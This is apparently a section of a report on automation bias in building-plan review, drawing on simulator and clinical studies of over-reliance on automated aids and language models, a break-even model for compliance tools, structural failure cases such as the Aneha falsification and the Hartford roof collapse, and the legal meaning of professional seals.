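When a report already lists a bedroom window as compliant, the examiner only has to decide whether there is any reason to doubt that, and can do so without opening another sheet. With a blank checklist, the examiner would have to find out whether the window complies. *Anchoring*, the tendency to start from a figure one has already seen and adjust it too little, adds to the problem. An examiner who has read "12.0 square feet" may think the window looks small on the elevation and settle on 10, when the clear opening is 4.8.

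*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that first measured how much less people search for information when they have an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

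Students with the aid made more omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. They also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (65%), even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

An aid can cause new errors and still be worth having. In one experiment with 100 events, students with an aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average, compared with 83.7 for students without one.

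The students who used the aid relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81%, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Those who agreed most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade account of the same research, gives Skitka's explanations: people prefer the path of least effort, work less hard when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. A designer who relies on the examiner, and an examiner who relies on the engineer's seal, are in a similar position.

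Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, when the warning system displayed a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down an engine without further signs would be less safe. When a building department asks its examiners how they use a tool, their answers may be just as sincere and misleading.

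An examiner may accept a tool's wrong verdict in several ways. They may never open the window schedule. They may open it, notice that only the lower half of the window slides, and assume the software has allowed for this. Or they may look straight at the relevant line without taking it in. The file, including the signed approval, won't show which of these happened.

In a follow-up experiment that Skitka describes in the same report, 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help either. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job was to check. Still, supervisors' attention is often similarly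 divided when they approve an examiner's work between meetings.

### Long runs of correct output and rare targets

The more times in a row a tool is right, the less reason its user has to check it. In plan review, a tool can seem more reliable than it is because examiners are not told about most of the noncompliant designs it passes. Applicants complain about an unnecessary flag within days, but an undersized window that the tool passed may go unreported for twenty years.

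People miss targets more often when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People give up sooner on each new picture after a long series of pictures without a tool.

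A compliance tool makes violations rarer among the items it passes, and a better tool makes them rarer still. If 15% of the 1,262 checks in Seattle's pilot involved a real violation, the middle assumption in the earlier table, about 7% of the items CivCheck passed would still contain one. If the tool had missed only 5% of the violations, that figure would drop below 1%, and an examiner could review a hundred passed items and find only one violation. The examiner would need unusual discipline to check the last item as carefully as the first.

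Searching luggage pictures is only loosely comparable to checking building drawings, because an examiner with a checklist knows which dimension to look for and can take longer over it. The effect probably matters most when the examiner is reading the drawings generally, looking for anything that seems wrong.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

More recent trials have given professionals advice from language models with deliberate errors added. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.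 For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups received advice, part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the second group, rather than because flawed advice led the first group into errors they would have avoided alone.

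Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated helpful reliance from false reliance by recording each physician's own answer first. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the medical sources it had retrieved, judged whether those sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

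In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the convincing sources were not assigned at random, so physicians may also have felt less sure about the questions that produced them. But the same effect is plausible in building work. A designer who would dismiss an unsupported claim that a building needs only one staircase might accept the claim if it cited a code section, even one that applies to another type of building.

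Showing the basis for an answer does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Similarly, a picture with the bedroom window highlighted in green would show which window the tool examined, but not that the tool had used the dimensions of the whole unit instead of the clear opening.

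*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7% of the assessments, and the rate was similar with and without time pressure. However, the experts' wrong estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

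Like Seattle's 6.4%, the 7% is a share of all the assessments, so the proportion of misleading advice that succeeded must be higher.

Results from a lung pathology trial were much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists saw an AI model's prediction, 120 of them with a wrong prediction. Only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from a pathologist adopting the wrong prediction. So professionals can resist most errors even when errors are this rare, at least when they have the tissue in front of them and know how to read it.

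*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassurance. In that trial, conducted during ordinary clinical work, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. Physicians were evidently not copying the assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

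### What expertise protects against

The clearest figures on experience come from a study of mammogram reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

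| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were good. The most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestions were bad, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a stronger benefit from training. Among about 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias in the more advanced group were roughly a tenth of those in the less advanced group. The researchers want a larger trial to confirm this.

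Knowing about AI seems to help less than knowing the subject. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning the strengths and weaknesses of language models and still did worse with flawed advice. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

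That last difference matters for certifiers because a person can check a wrong instruction against the gauge, but nothing prompts them to look when an event goes unannounced. An examiner with thirty years of experience may well notice on the elevation that a bedroom window looks small, but may never turn to that drawing if the report lists no problems on that floor.

### How far plan review resembles the experiments

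The share of wrong advice that caused harm ranged from one in ten wrong predictions for the lung pathologists to two in three wrong instructions for the students. Several conditions that differed between these experiments also differ between building departments.

One factor is whether professionals make their own judgment before seeing the tool's. In Seattle's pilot, reviewers finished their own check before seeing CivCheck's verdicts, much as the dermatologists answered first. In Honolulu, the tool has checked applications before they reach an examiner, which is closer to the mammogram experiment. Professionals who commit to an answer first have something to defend, but the order may not be decisive on its own. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first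 or second.

The effort of checking probably matters more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The students could verify an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas checking the townhouse window can require several sheets and the manufacturer's data. The simulator experiments may therefore understate the risk in plan review here. The items most at risk are those that take longest to check, and these are often difficult for the tool too.

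The mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, and the recommendations in Pakistan were flawed 50% of the time. A certifier who saw errors that often would surely notice. Seattle's figure of about 7% is closer to the rates in the flight simulator, where the aid missed 6% of events, and the lung trial, where just over 2% of predictions were wrong.

Examiners have advantages that the students lacked. The gauge in the simulator returned to normal after ten seconds, but an examiner can keep looking at a drawing and telephone the architect if in doubt. Examiners are also professionals who put their names on the approval. (The later discussion of liability covers experiments on whether such accountability makes people check more carefully.) But Wan and colleagues describe officials, especially in rural or poorly resourced jurisdictions, who struggle with laborious and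 costly manual reviews. Their departments have the least time to check a compliance tool, although they would benefit most from one.

No experiment has combined these conditions with real certifiers and real drawings, so we don't know what share of wrong passes a typical examiner would overlook. We can still calculate how large that share would have to be before the tool did more harm than good.

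### When a fallible tool still helps

Suppose a design contains 100 violations. A reviewer working alone misses 30 of them, and the tool misses 43, based on the miss rate in the middle row of the Seattle table. The tool is worse than the reviewer at finding violations, which raises the question of whether the reviewer should use it at all.

If the reviewer follows every flag, the 57 violations the tool found get corrected. The other 43 are among the items it passed. If the reviewer, reassured by the report, overlooks 80% of those, about 34 violations remain, more than the 30 the reviewer would have missed alone. If the reviewer overlooks only 50%, about 22 remain.

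Let *t* be the tool's miss rate, *u* the reviewer's miss rate without the tool, and *s* the share of wrongly passed violations that the reviewer overlooks when using it. With the tool, the fraction of violations remaining is *t* × *s*. Without it, the fraction is *u*. The two are equal when

*s* = *u* / *t*

which here is 0.30 / 0.43, or about 70%. A reviewer who overlooks less than 70% of what the tool wrongly passed does better with the tool than alone. Put the other way round, the reviewer has to catch at least three in ten of the tool's misses.

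The break-even point depends heavily on the tool. The next table keeps the reviewer's own miss rate at 30% and uses all three miss rates calculated from Seattle's figures.

| Tool's miss rate | Violations left if the reviewer overlooks 80% of the tool's misses | Violations left if the reviewer overlooks 50% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 51 | 32 | 47% |
| 43% | 34 | 22 | 70% |
| 32% | 26 | 16 | 94% |

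If the tool misses fewer violations than the reviewer, *u* / *t* is greater than 1, and the combination cannot do worse than the reviewer alone, however little attention the reviewer pays to the items the tool passed. A very good reviewer has more to lose. One who misses only 10 of the 100 violations alone would do no better with the tool that misses 43% if they overlooked 23% of the violations it passed. They would have to keep finding more than three-quarters of those violations for the tool to help.

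A compliance tool helps by finding violations that the reviewer would have missed. It does harm when the reviewer relies on it and overlooks violations that they would otherwise have found. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss half of the 43 violations that the tool misses, because they are hard for people too. Those make up 21.5 of the reviewer's 30 misses, and the tool finds the other 8.5. Using the tool therefore prevents 8.5 misses if the reviewer stays just as careful. The reviewer can be somewhat less careful with the passed items and still miss fewer violations than when working alone, but the advantage is gone once this adds more than 8.5 misses.

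These results rest on assumptions. Nobody has measured the 30%, and the 43% depends on a guess about how common violations were in Seattle. The model counts every violation equally, so a missing handrail bracket matters as much as a missing fire door. It assumes that the reviewer acts on every correct flag, that each correction works, and that unnecessary flags take up no time. It also leaves out the hours the tool might save. A reviewer who spent those hours checking the passed items could miss fewer violations than before, but one who was given a longer queue could miss more.

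The same office may also be above the break-even point for one rule and below it for another. For example, a tool that rarely misreads corridor widths could be safe to follow on those but harmful to follow on escape windows.

### The cost of distrust

On a narrow task, a reviewer who ignores a good tool to be careful can miss more violations than one who trusts it too much. SNACC, the research system that checked one chapter of a building code, missed 1.3% of violations. A reviewer who accepted all its passes without looking would let through about 1 violation in 100, far fewer than a reviewer who ignored the tool and missed, say, 30 in 100 working alone.

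Physicians have left good advice unused in a similar way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model along with their usual resources, and others only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with the model evidently missed most of the improvement it could have given them, though how they worded their questions may explain part of the gap.

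Some physicians now go further, arguing in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats people and AI together. If that held for building rules, an examiner who reviewed the results of such a tool would make them worse. But nobody has shown that any compliance tool consistently beats plan examiners on ordinary permit drawings, and a tool that misses between a third and two-thirds of violations probably does not.

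In building practice, distrust often begins when users cannot check a result. Gade and Svidt (2021), in *Exploration of Practitioner Experiences of Flexibility and Transparency*, give the example of a program that assesses room heights. Users who cannot see how it arrived at a height cannot confirm that it measured the right thing. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that such users lose trust in the system, often reject it and return to their previous methods. Gade and Svidt think it is too simple to attribute this to a general resistance to change, as researchers tend to do. Similarly, *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about language models often came from the lack of visible evidence for a diagnosis.

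An examiner is right not to sign off on the strength of "escape window: pass" alone. But this suspicion becomes a problem when the examiner extends it to flags that take a minute to confirm, such as a 41-inch corridor whose width is marked on the plan.

Unnecessary flags encourage this. In the middle row of the Seattle table, CivCheck would have raised about 108 correct flags and 24 unnecessary ones, so almost one flag in five would have been a false alarm. If *d* is the share of correct flags that the reviewer dismisses along with the false ones, the fraction of violations remaining becomes

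*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *d*

A reviewer who overlooks half of the violations the tool misses lets about 22 violations through instead of 30. If that reviewer also dismisses 15% of the tool's correct flags, another 8.5 get through, which eliminates the benefit.

The same examiner can also distrust a tool and over-rely on it at the same time. A flag means writing a correction and perhaps arguing about it with the applicant, and a pass avoids that work, so a tired examiner has a motive to doubt the flags and believe the passes. With the 43% tool, a reviewer who dismisses one correct flag in five and overlooks 80% of the wrong passes leaves about 46 violations in the design, 50% more than the same reviewer would miss without a tool.

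## Building failures in which calculations were certified without adequate checking

Inquiries into building failures record what certifiers did in practice and which check was missing. They can't show how often certifiers approve wrong calculations, because nobody reopens the calculations for a building that has no apparent problems. In the cases in Japan, Hartford and Christchurch, engineers had used structural analysis software, which calculates the forces in a building's frame and how far it will move. Each case involved a different mixture of faulty input, dishonesty and lack of skill.

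### Falsified calculations in Japan

By the early 2000s, Japanese engineers could use programs that did the whole calculation, from the loads on a building to the comparison with legal requirements. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) approved many of these programs, which made them close to government-endorsed compliance tools.

In October 2005 eHomes, a private company licensed to approve building plans, told Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (MLIT) that some structural calculations it had received might be false. They came from Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural design as a subcontractor. By the end of March 2006 the authorities had found 106 buildings with falsified calculations, 98 of them Aneha's, and four more with apparent errors, according to the final report of an MLIT investigation committee, *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会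 報告書* (2006). Of the 88 buildings whose strength had been recalculated, 75 fell below the legal minimum.

MLIT's *第４回 構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 議事録* (2006) records the head of the ministry's housing bureau telling the committee in January 2006 how Aneha's methods had changed. The early falsifications were timid and hard to spot, but in the last three years or so Aneha had boldly run the program with reduced forces and attached the passing output to the back of the file. If a frame needs to resist 100 units of earthquake force and can resist only 60, entering 50 produces a pass without any program error. The official argued that a reviewer who missed the bolder falsifications was more at fault than one who missed the early ones.

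Aneha was listed as a designer on the application in only three of the first 21 cases, because the law required just one architect's name, and this was usually the architect who had hired him. The committee found that these lead architects had not checked the structural work, and the ministry revoked the licences of eight of them.

Reviewers at 29 public authorities and six private companies then approved the plans. Much of the public anger was directed at the private companies, which a 1998 reform had allowed to do this work. Of the first 100 falsified cases, they had approved 56 and public officials 44. Private companies were by then handling about the same share of all approvals, 56%, but their share had been smaller in earlier years, when some of the false calculations were approved. The comparison may therefore make their record look better than it was.

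#### What the reviewers had in front of them

An applicant who used a government-approved program could leave out the documents showing the steps of the calculation. MLIT's *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について 中間報告* (2006), an interim report by an advisory council, found that in over 90% of cases involving an approved program, the engineer had not run the calculation straight through and had not used this concession. It also estimated that about a fifth of all structural calculations came from programs without approval. In all these cases, the reviewer was supposed to examine the working as well as the result. The council gave no separate figure for the falsified buildings, but if they were typical, the reviewer usually had the working.

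The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005) reported that the calculations for a ten-storey building could run to up to 200 or 300 pages, and quoted an official at a certification company who thought it impossible to check them all. Japanese law normally allowed 21 days for the whole application.

Some useful checks would have taken much less time than reading every page. When the ministry inspected reviewing offices after the scandal, it found that some had not looked for abnormal stresses or error messages, or had not properly compared the column and beam sizes in the calculations with those on the drawings. Repeating the calculations was also feasible for a few suspect buildings. The ministry received the documents for the first one on a Friday in November 2005, and its experts worked through the night to produce results by late Saturday. No reviewing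 office could have done that for every application, and the committee's interim report warned against attempting it.

Recalculation was not always conclusive, because some buildings that failed under one legally accepted method passed under another, or passed when an engineer modelled the frame differently.

#### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries mainly blamed fraud, but they also blamed trust in the software. The committee's interim report, MLIT's *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 中間報告* (2006), concluded that even technical staff at reviewing offices appeared to have blindly trusted approved programs. The final report described a common assumption that any output from an approved program was lawful, so reviewers rarely examined the model behind it. This is the clearest official finding of over-reliance on software in building approval, although it rests on hearings and the committee's judgement,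 not on measurements of what reviewers did.

The committee also named as causes growing caseloads, rules that had become more technical than many officials could follow, and some private companies' competition on low fees and speed. It thought that approved programs had allowed engineers with poor skills to produce calculations that looked complete.

Reviewers trusted ministry approval of a program more than they should have. Developers told the committee that they kept fixing bugs and updating the programs after approval, so the version an engineer used could differ from the one the ministry had examined. After the scandal, some authorities reportedly refused any calculation that did not come from an approved program. The committee objected that approval had never guaranteed that a particular calculation was right.

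#### The independent check

The advisory council proposed that structural experts at a separate body review the calculations for buildings above a certain height or size. If the designer had used an approved program, the experts would receive the input data electronically. They would first consider whether the program suited the building and whether the inputs made sense. This would guard against reduced forces, which would produce the same false pass on every run. They would then re-enter the data and run the calculation themselves to guard against altered printouts.

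The revised law took effect in June 2007. It required submissions to state clearly which architect was responsible and to undergo peer review, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry*. A year later, the structural engineers' association JSCA complained in *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008) that some reviewers who did not understand the purpose of the rules were demanding unnecessary calculations.

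GBRC, one of the bodies that still carry out the peer review, describes in *室課紹介 第14回 構造判定部 審査課* (2025) a team of eight staff reviewers, many of them former designers, and more than 70 outside experts. It accepts that even specialists differ somewhat in what they object to, and holds regular meetings to reduce the differences.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978. The arena was empty, but some 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there a few hours earlier. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws heavily on the investigation by Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers hired by a panel that the city had appointed.

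The roof was a 300-by-360-foot space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. The structural engineers, Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman, had proposed an unusual layout to save money and used a computer analysis to check that it was safe. Their model included the main bars of the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals between them, but left out the smaller bracing bars. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some bars carried weight at their midpoints.

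The missing bracing mattered because of buckling. A long, slender bar under compression can bow sideways and give way well before the steel itself is crushed. For an ideal bar with hinged ends, the load at which this happens is

*P* = π²*EI* / *L*²

where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and *L* is the length between the points that hold it in place. Doubling *L* divides the load by four. The design assumed that braces held the 30-foot bars of the top layer at their midpoints, so that *L* was 15 feet. In the finished roof, the outer bars had no such brace, and the inner bars had one that worked in only one direction. By this formula, a bar that depended on its midpoint brace would buckle at a quarter of the expected load.

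Lev Zetlin Associates calculated that the worst-affected bars were overloaded by 852%, carrying about nine and a half times the load they should have. The roof collapsed under 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, though it should have held at least 140. The investigators thought the designers would have seen the problem if their model had included the missing bars and loads, and did not blame the program's arithmetic.

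The engineers also had evidence from the structure itself. While the frame was still on the ground, the inspection agency reported excessive sagging at some joints. Once in position, the frame sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted, and the engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. The outer panels did not fit, so the subcontractor had to alter their supports. After the arena opened, the public complained about the visible sag, according to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, and the designers again defended their work.

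No independent reviewer checked the design. The city's licensing and inspection department usually required a peer review for projects of this size but did not require one here, and the investigators thought a second opinion would probably have exposed the faults. The construction manager had also refused to pay for a structural engineer to oversee the work on site.

A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed with Lev Zetlin that the design was grossly wrong but concluded from its own computer analysis that the bars had twisted rather than bowed. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. The designers also disputed the Lev Zetlin findings. The parties settled out of court after six years, so no judge ruled on the cause.

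Martin and Delatte conclude that overconfidence in the computer played a large part in the failure. The engineers' response to the measured sag supports this conclusion, because the measurement directly tested the prediction and contradicted it. But the cost-cutting and the missing review did not depend on a computer. The engineer Henry Petroski, whom they quote, saw a less direct connection, in which computers let designers trim every part to the minimum and so leave little margin for anyone's mistakes.

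### The CTV building

The six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) building in Christchurch, New Zealand, collapsed in the earthquake of 22 February 2011, killing 115 people. In 2012, the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission found serious faults in the building's 1986 design. David Harding, an engineer at Alan Reay Consultants, used a program called ETABS for the earthquake analysis. He had little experience of buildings of this kind, and the Commission found that Alan Reay, the firm's principal, should not have left him to work without supervision or a review of the design.

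Some of the worst faults were in details that an engineer has to design after the analysis. The floors were too weakly connected to the concrete walls on the north side, which resisted much of the earthquake force. The columns lacked the reinforcement to keep standing when the building swayed.

The city council's reviewing engineer, Graeme Tapper, had raised questions about the structural documents in August 1986. The council issued the permit the following month. The Commission concluded that it should not have, because the design did not comply with the council's bylaw. In 1990, twenty-one years before the collapse, an engineer from another firm who was examining the building for a possible buyer noticed one of its major faults, the poor connections to the north walls. Contractors later added steel on some floors, but other weaknesses remained.

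The CTV building was designed using ETABS software, but the Commission's criticisms concern competence, supervision and the council's review. They do not establish that trust in ETABS caused the collapse, so the building is poor evidence of over-reliance on software.

### Grenfell Tower

People can defer to one another in the same way without any program. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, after a refurbishment that had covered the building in combustible cladding. The public inquiry's final report, published in 2024, criticised the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor for failing to make sure that the cladding was safe. The subcontractor, Harley Facades, appeared to have thought that others on the project, and ultimately building control, would take care of fire safety. The local council's building control department did not obtain enough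 information about the cladding and did not recognise the danger. (Later changes to these duties in England belong to the discussion of what a signature attests in law.)

A compliance tool could become one more party for everyone to rely on.

### How far the cases apply to compliance tools

A certifier who doubts a result may be tempted to run the program again. In most of these cases that would not have helped.

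| Fault | Would the same program, run again on the same input, reveal it? | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered printout (Japan) | Yes | Compare the printout with a new run |
| Reduced earthquake forces (Japan) | No | Compare the forces entered with those the law requires |
| Bracing left out of the model (Hartford) | No | Compare the model with the drawings, or the predicted sag with the measured sag |
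| Weak connections (Christchurch) | No | Examine the connections on the drawings |

The last three checks all require going back to the building or its drawings, as the bedroom window's clear opening did.

Hartford's engineers received a measurement that contradicted the computer analysis before the roof was finished. There is seldom such a warning when a compliance tool wrongly passes a design, because a fault such as a corridor that is too narrow does not cause visible sagging.

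These cases provide little evidence about tools that make their own mistakes. As far as the inquiries established, the structural programs calculated correctly, but people gave them false or incomplete inputs. By contrast, some of CivCheck's wrong passes in Seattle presumably came from the tool misreading the drawings. A certifier using such a tool has to watch for both kinds of error. The cases, three disasters and a fraud, also do not show how many bad designs software has helped engineers catch.

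The Japanese case applies most directly, because reviewers there relied on an official endorsement. An applicant who can run a city's tool before filing could copy Aneha's later method, for example by entering a false fire rating for a door and submitting the passing result. A compliance tool can also change after a city has tested it, as Japan's approved programs did, so the city needs to know whether the version it uses is the one it tested.

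## What a professional's signature attests in law

The Japanese architects who put their names to Aneha's buildings had not checked his structural work. A certifier who signs based on a tool's report may be doing something similar, depending on what they attest by signing. They may attest that the design complies, that they took proper care, or that they did the work personally. Many signatures mean more than one of these.

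The townhouse window has a clear opening of 4.8 square feet, below the minimum of 5.7. An architect who certifies that it complies has made a false statement, however carefully she worked. If she certifies only that she took reasonable steps, her statement may be true, for instance because the manufacturer had published the wrong dimensions. If the window were large enough but she signed after reading nothing but "escape window: pass", her statement that it complies would be true, but a statement that she took reasonable steps, or checked the plans herself, would probably be false.

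### The American seal

Each American state licenses its own engineers and architects and decides what their seals mean. *Upon Further Review* (2020) gives a general account for engineers. It comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body whose ethics board publishes opinions on invented or anonymised cases. According to this account, an engineer who seals a document claims to have prepared it or directly supervised the work, gives an opinion that it meets the usual standards of practice, and presents it as fit for a code official to review.

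In law, a professional's signature is weaker than a promise that every dimension complies, but busy plan examiners may take the seal as a reason to check less.

The seal itself may be fake. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's engineering board, describes a rising national trend of people fraudulently selling designs through freelancing websites under real engineers' licence numbers.

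NSPE's opinions are not law, but state licensing rules contain the same idea, called responsible charge. North Carolina's rule, as Evans describes it, requires an engineer to have direct control of the work and full professional knowledge of it. The engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work both while it is in progress and at the end, and must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. The engineer must also keep the records and prove all this if the board asks. The board can restrict an engineer's practice or order further education or a new examination, and state boards can also suspend or revoke a licence.

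The *Rules of Conduct* of NCARB, the national council of state architecture boards, define responsible control as the amount of control and detailed knowledge that architects applying the professional standard of care ordinarily exercise while preparing a submission. The Iowa Architectural Examining Board's *Rules of conduct* (2025) use almost the same definition for what they call "responsible charge".

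NSPE's ethics board has repeatedly ruled on how much work an engineer may leave to others. In Case 86-2, a chief engineer sealed plans prepared by his staff. He had too many projects to review each design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board held that sealing the plans was unethical unless he had prepared them or checked them in detail. Many engineers objected that this ruling would put a large part of the profession in breach of the code.

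Four years later, in Case 90-6, the board relaxed its position. One engineer had used a computer-aided drafting system himself, and another had directed people who used it. The board decided that both could seal the drawings. It also revised its earlier conclusion to let engineers seal other people's plans after checking and reviewing them "in some detail". NSPE later explained that the ethics code has to reflect reasonable practice and should not set an impossible standard. The board was probably right that the 1986 standard was unworkable in a large firm. But it lowered the standard because engineers were too busy to meet it, and lack of time is also a reason for relying on a compliance tool.

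A final check is still not enough if the engineer had no part in the design. In *Upon Further Review*, a sprinkler contractor asked a fire protection engineer to review and seal a finished layout. The engineer had the expertise to check it, but the board advised him to decline and offer to start the design process himself, with the contractor then working out the layout from his design.

In a case about underground utility lines, a public agency's staff chose the repair method for each section, and a consulting firm drew up their choices. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal the drawings. The firm had asked for data on the condition of the pipes but never received it, so the engineer could not have verified the repairs. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) concluded that sealing the drawings would be unethical. Its definition of responsible charge explicitly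 excludes reviewing someone else's completed documents without having been involved in the design.

States can make exceptions. Utah's statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, allows a licensee in some situations to seal work after "a thorough review" and any necessary corrections.

### Private reviewers who swear to compliance

A public plan examiner in the United States does not usually swear to anything. Under the model building code used by most states, a permit does not approve any violation in the drawings, so an owner whose permit was issued in error may still have to correct the work. Some states now let owners hire a private reviewer instead of the examiner, and these reviewers make much more explicit statements.

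Section 553.791 of the Florida Statutes, *Alternative plans review and inspection* (2026), governs private review of building plans. The *private provider* must be a licensed engineer, architect or building code administrator, and cannot review a building that the provider's own firm designed or built. After finding that the plans comply, the provider signs an affidavit under oath stating "to the best of the private provider's knowledge and belief" that the provider reviewed the plans and that they comply with the applicable codes. The affidavit does not cover the state's separate fire prevention code.

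The same section expressly allows the provider to use "an automated or software-based plans review system" for a *single-trade* review, which is limited to one trade, such as plumbing or electrical work. The category also includes reroofing, solar panels, water heaters and the replacement of doors and windows. There is no similar permission for reviewing a whole building, but no prohibition either. A provider could presumably use a compliance tool to help review the six flats, but would have less legal support for treating its output as the review.

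Suppose a Florida owner replaces the townhouse's bedroom window and the escape rule's full minimum size applies. The software multiplies the window's dimensions in the schedule, 36 by 48 inches, and passes the window. The provider reads the report and swears that they reviewed the plans and that, as far as they know, the plans comply.

The city has little opportunity to find the mistake. Its building official is not allowed to review plans that a private provider has found compliant, except for matters such as local ordinances and flood rules. The city may audit the provider, normally no more than four times a year and with five business days' notice, but only to check that the provider completed the affidavit and carried out the inspections, and it may not repeat the plan review. The application must contain the information that the software reviewed, but the section does not require the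 affidavit to name the software. A 2025 bill analysis from the Florida Legislature described a version that would have let the provider name it there.

The section seems inconsistent on one point. If the provider is an engineer or architect and seals the affidavit, the official has ten business days to issue the permit or list the specific features that breach the code. An official could hardly list those features without reviewing the plans. If the official does neither in time, the law treats the application as approved.

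California's scheme is narrower. The *California Residential Private Permitting Review Act* (AB 253, 2025) covers new residential buildings of one to ten homes with no occupied floor more than 40 feet above the ground, along with some additions and conversions. The six flats would qualify. The owner may hire a private reviewer if the city expects to take more than 30 business days to check a complete application, or has not decided within that time. The reviewer must be an engineer or architect who also holds a plan examiner's certificate and has no financial interest in the project.

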